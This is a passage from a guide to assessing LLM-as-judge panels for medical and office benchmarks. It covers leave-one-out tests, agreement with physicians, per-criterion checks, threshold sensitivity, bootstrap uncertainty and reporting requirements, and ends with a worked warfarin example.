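An evaluator can also use the doctor's verdicts to compare the rules. Alabert and Farré measured how many sound and faulty outputs each procedure passed, and the same can be done with expert verdicts in place of the truth. The rule with the compulsory warning passes all three answers that the doctor passed and one of the three that the doctor failed, while the any-three rule with conclusion-based pooling passes all six.

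An evaluator who picks the best rule this way needs to test it on new outputs, because its success may be partly luck. In *AI Consilium*, a benchmark of medical second opinions written by LLMs, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) tuned their judge's instructions on 80 cases and tested them on 30 others. Tuning lowered the judge's average error on the safety criterion from 0.78 to 0.73 points for the 80 cases but raised it from 1.00 to 1.07 for the other 30.

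### Leaving out one judge at a time

Removing a judge should show whether the verdict depends on that judge. With a panel of three, one judge's vote decides the result only when the other two disagree.

The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* reports this test for its three LLM judges, which decide whether answers about office documents contain particular statements. The last column is calculated from the published tie rates. Every split vote makes two of the three pairs of judges disagree, so the share of split votes is half the sum of the tie rates, or 23.6%. Subtracting the tie rate in a judge's row from 23.6% gives the share of statements on which the other two outvoted that judge.

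| Judge left out | Statements this judge marked "met" | Other two tie | Other two outvote this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.5% | 14.0% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 53.6% | 22.0% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.7% | 11.1% | 12% |

The panel's verdict matched GPT-5.4's on about 98% of the statements, because GPT-5.4's verdicts nearly always fell between those of a more lenient judge and a stricter one. GPT-5.4 alone would have given almost the same results, though the benchmark's designers could only learn this by running all three judges. They still conclude that all three are worth keeping.

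The test also shows that the rule for ties can matter a lot. Without GPT-5.4, the panel would mark roughly 42% of the statements "met" if ties counted as "not met", and roughly 64% if they counted as "met".

Leaving out a judge can also reveal favouritism. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the last user message in 50 health conversations and checked whether four models acknowledged that information was missing. The four judges came from the same companies as the four models. The judge from GPT-5.5's company was about 10 percentage points more likely to approve GPT-5.5's answers than that judge's general leniency would explain. When that judge was left out, GPT-5.5 no longer looked like the safest model.

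The small panel limits the evidence that judges favour their own company's models. Afrasyab compared the real pairing of judges and models with all 24 possible pairings and got a p-value of 0.04 (about one in 24), the lowest the test can give. Leaving out the judge from each model's own company means a different set of three judges grades each model, so the resulting order isn't a corrected ranking.

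A judge who disagrees with the rest isn't necessarily wrong. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), five LLMs and six clinicians graded answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised agreement among the LLMs to about the level of agreement among the clinicians. But average chance-corrected agreement was already much higher between pairs of LLMs (0.53) than between LLMs and clinicians (0.22). Higher agreement within the LLM panel therefore doesn't show that its grades have moved closer to the clinicians'.

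Leaving out judges also can't reveal an error they all make. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a model called Jev made 83 confident errors on items that all the LLM judges had also graded. The median verdict of three LLMs matched Jev's wrong answer on 82 of them.

### Comparing the panel with physicians

Expert grades can expose errors that all the LLM judges share. In *MedRealMM*, a benchmark of online medical consultations in China, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) had physicians and three LLM judges grade the same answers from Claude Opus 4.7. The sample had 200 cases and 1,797 criteria.

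| Graded by | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians | 59.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 52.0% |
| GPT-5 | 49.3% |

Physicians scored the model about 7 points higher than Kimi and Gemini did, and 10 points higher than GPT-5 did. With a cut-off of 55%, the model would pass if physicians graded it and fail if any of the LLMs did. The difference came mainly from criteria that describe something good. GPT-5's chance-corrected agreement with the physicians was 0.77 on those criteria and 0.92 on criteria that describe faults.

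Zhou and colleagues consider this agreement good enough to support automated grading. That is reasonable for ranking models if the judges are equally strict with all of them. This sample can't show whether the judges are, because it contains only one model's answers.

A difference in strictness between judges causes more trouble when a rule has a threshold. The threshold of ten out of 30 criteria in *ClinConsensus* comes from physicians' grades, but the main scores use verdicts from GPT-5.1. In a comparison, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria "met", while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. That averages about 11 criteria per answer for GPT-5.1 and 15 or 16 for the physicians, so the threshold is much harder to reach with GPT-5.1 as judge. *ClinConsensus* presents this as a conservative choice. An evaluator who wants the threshold to keep its original meaning should set it with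 grades from the judges who will apply it.

LLM judges are sometimes more lenient than people. In Afrasyab's study, they approved between 66% and 84% of a sample of 50 answers, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. The strictest LLM was 14 percentage points more lenient than one clinician and 4 points stricter than the other. An evaluator who compares a judge with only one expert can't tell whether the judge is biased or the expert is unusual.

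No single correction would suit every panel of LLM judges, but an evaluator can estimate one for a particular panel. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found its LLM jury consistently stricter than expert panels and used 300 expert scores to calibrate it. Adding the same number of points to every score can correct the average, but it can't help if the judges score worse answers above better ones.

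### Checking judges on each criterion

An LLM judge can match experts on average and still be unreliable on the one criterion that decides the verdict. Bokov and colleagues therefore recommend checking it against physicians separately on each criterion. In one study they review, Williams and colleagues counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs on a five-point scale. The best judge, Claude 4.1 Opus, met this standard on four of 11 criteria. An equally weighted average of all five LLMs met it on one, and a jury with tuned weights met it on five.

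The judges were especially bad at detecting demographic bias. Nearly all of them gave every answer a perfect score on this criterion, while the clinicians saw potential for bias in some answers. An all-must-pass rule that included the criterion would seem to protect against bias but would almost never fail an answer for it.

Bokov and colleagues found similar differences in their own judge. On a scale of 0 to 3, its average error after tuning was 0.50 points for the management plan, 0.63 for factual grounding, 1.07 for safety and 1.67 for the final conclusion. Scoring every final conclusion 1.5 would be off by at most 1.5 points, so the judge did worse on that criterion than a constant score would have, unless penalties the researchers added to the error measure explain the excess. They still treat low scores for the final conclusion as the models' main weakness, which is hard to establish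 with such an unreliable judge.

These results are easier to interpret alongside experts' agreement with one another. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of answers to eye-care questions, an LLM judge's chance-corrected agreement with a senior ophthalmologist was higher than a junior doctor's on accuracy (0.79 versus 0.66) but lower on completeness (0.44 versus 0.57).

Clear definitions may help an LLM judge agree with human graders. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement between its judge and physicians when both used the same four well-defined categories to classify answers to surgical patients' questions. That study tested one classification per answer, so it doesn't show that agreement would be as high on every criterion of a long rubric.

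For a gate such as the ibuprofen warning, the evaluator should separately measure how often the judge wrongly marks the gate "met" and how often the judge wrongly marks it "not met". These errors cause very different harm, and a single agreement figure combines them.

### Results close to a cut-off

An evaluator can test the weights by recomputing the verdicts with every set of weights that the experts consider reasonable and listing the outputs whose verdicts change. Suppose each of the six answers is scored with a weighted sum of the majority verdicts on the criteria, and passes if it reaches 0.7. With equal weights, answers 4 and 5 both score 0.75 and pass. If the warning has a weight of 0.4 and the other criteria 0.2 each, answer 4 falls to 0.6 and fails, while answer 5 rises to 0.8. Only answer 4's verdict changes.

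Averages over a whole benchmark need the same test. On the professional questions in the *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 59.3% when every statement counted equally, 61.0% with experts' weights, and 62.7% when every question counted equally. It came first under all three methods, but with a cut-off of 60% it would fail under the first and pass under the other two.

It also helps to count the outputs just below a threshold. In *ClinConsensus*, 2,608 of the 27,500 answers got no credit because they met only eight or nine criteria. Lowering the threshold by two criteria would have given some credit to these answers, nearly a tenth of the total.

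Chance matters too. Suppose 164 of 200 outputs pass, a rate of 82%, and the organisation requires 80%. A bootstrap estimates how much this rate might vary with a different sample:

1. Draw 200 outputs at random from the batch, allowing repeats, and keep all the judges' verdicts on each output together.
2. Apply the pooling procedure and decision rule, and calculate the pass rate.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

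Here the range is about 77% to 87%, and about a fifth of the repetitions fall below 80%, so the organisation can't be confident that the system meets its standard. If the pass rate stayed at 82%, the organisation would need to grade about 1,400 outputs to bring the lower end of the range up to 80%.

Outputs that share a prompt aren't independent. Afrasyab's 50 answers came from 33 prompts, so his bootstrap resampled prompts instead of individual answers. When every output passes, a bootstrap gives an interval with no width, because every repetition gives 100%. Afrasyab uses Wilson intervals for simple proportions, which avoid this problem. If 60 of 60 outputs pass, the Wilson interval runs from 94% to 100%.

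Regrading the same answers measures only part of the uncertainty in a score. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* collected each system's answers three times and graded each set three times. GPT-5.5's score had a standard deviation of 0.45 points between sets of answers and 0.15 points between gradings of the same set. The paper concluded that collecting more answers was a better use of its budget than grading the same ones again.

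The reported 95% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 58.2% to 60.5%, but it doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of questions. If scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of 25 points, the choice of 120 questions would add a standard error of 2.3 points. An evaluator who wants to generalise to new questions should therefore resample questions in the bootstrap.

### What to report

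*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found that many studies describe how well LLM judges match experts but say little about reproducibility. It warns that differences between published results may come from study design and reporting instead of from the judges. For other people to reproduce an overall verdict, a report needs to state:

- the decision rule, including weights, cut-offs, vetoes, caps and any clipping of scores
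- the pooling order, and how many votes each criterion needs
- what happens to ties
- what happens when a verdict is missing, unreadable or "cannot assess"
- the exact judge models, their settings and their instructions
- which of these choices the evaluator made after seeing results
- the results on each criterion, next to the total

Missing verdicts are easy to overlook. *ClinConsensus* counts an unreadable verdict as "not met", while Bokov and colleagues leave it out of the average, so the same judge output could produce different scores. Afrasyab sets a good example by listing which analyses he planned in advance and which he added in response to reviewers.

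Results on individual criteria often explain a total score that would mislead on its own. In *MedRealMM*, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 met more positive criteria than the physicians' original replies did, but scored lower because they also committed more of the listed faults. In *ClinConsensus*, models met 60.2% of general criteria, such as communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of criteria about the clinical content of the case.

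For the six warfarin answers, a short report could read as follows:

> An answer passes if it meets at least three of the four criteria, one of which must be the ibuprofen warning. Three judges vote on each criterion, and two "met" votes are enough. If one judge's verdict is missing and the other two disagree, a person decides. Four of six answers passed. The majority marked the facts "met" in five answers, the warning in four, the dose in six and suitability in five. Pooling the judges' overall verdicts instead would have given the same results. A doctor who had not seen the rubric agreed with five of the six verdicts but failed one answer that had passed, because it ignored a recent fall. We chose this rule after comparing three rules on the same six answers and have not yet tested it on new ones.
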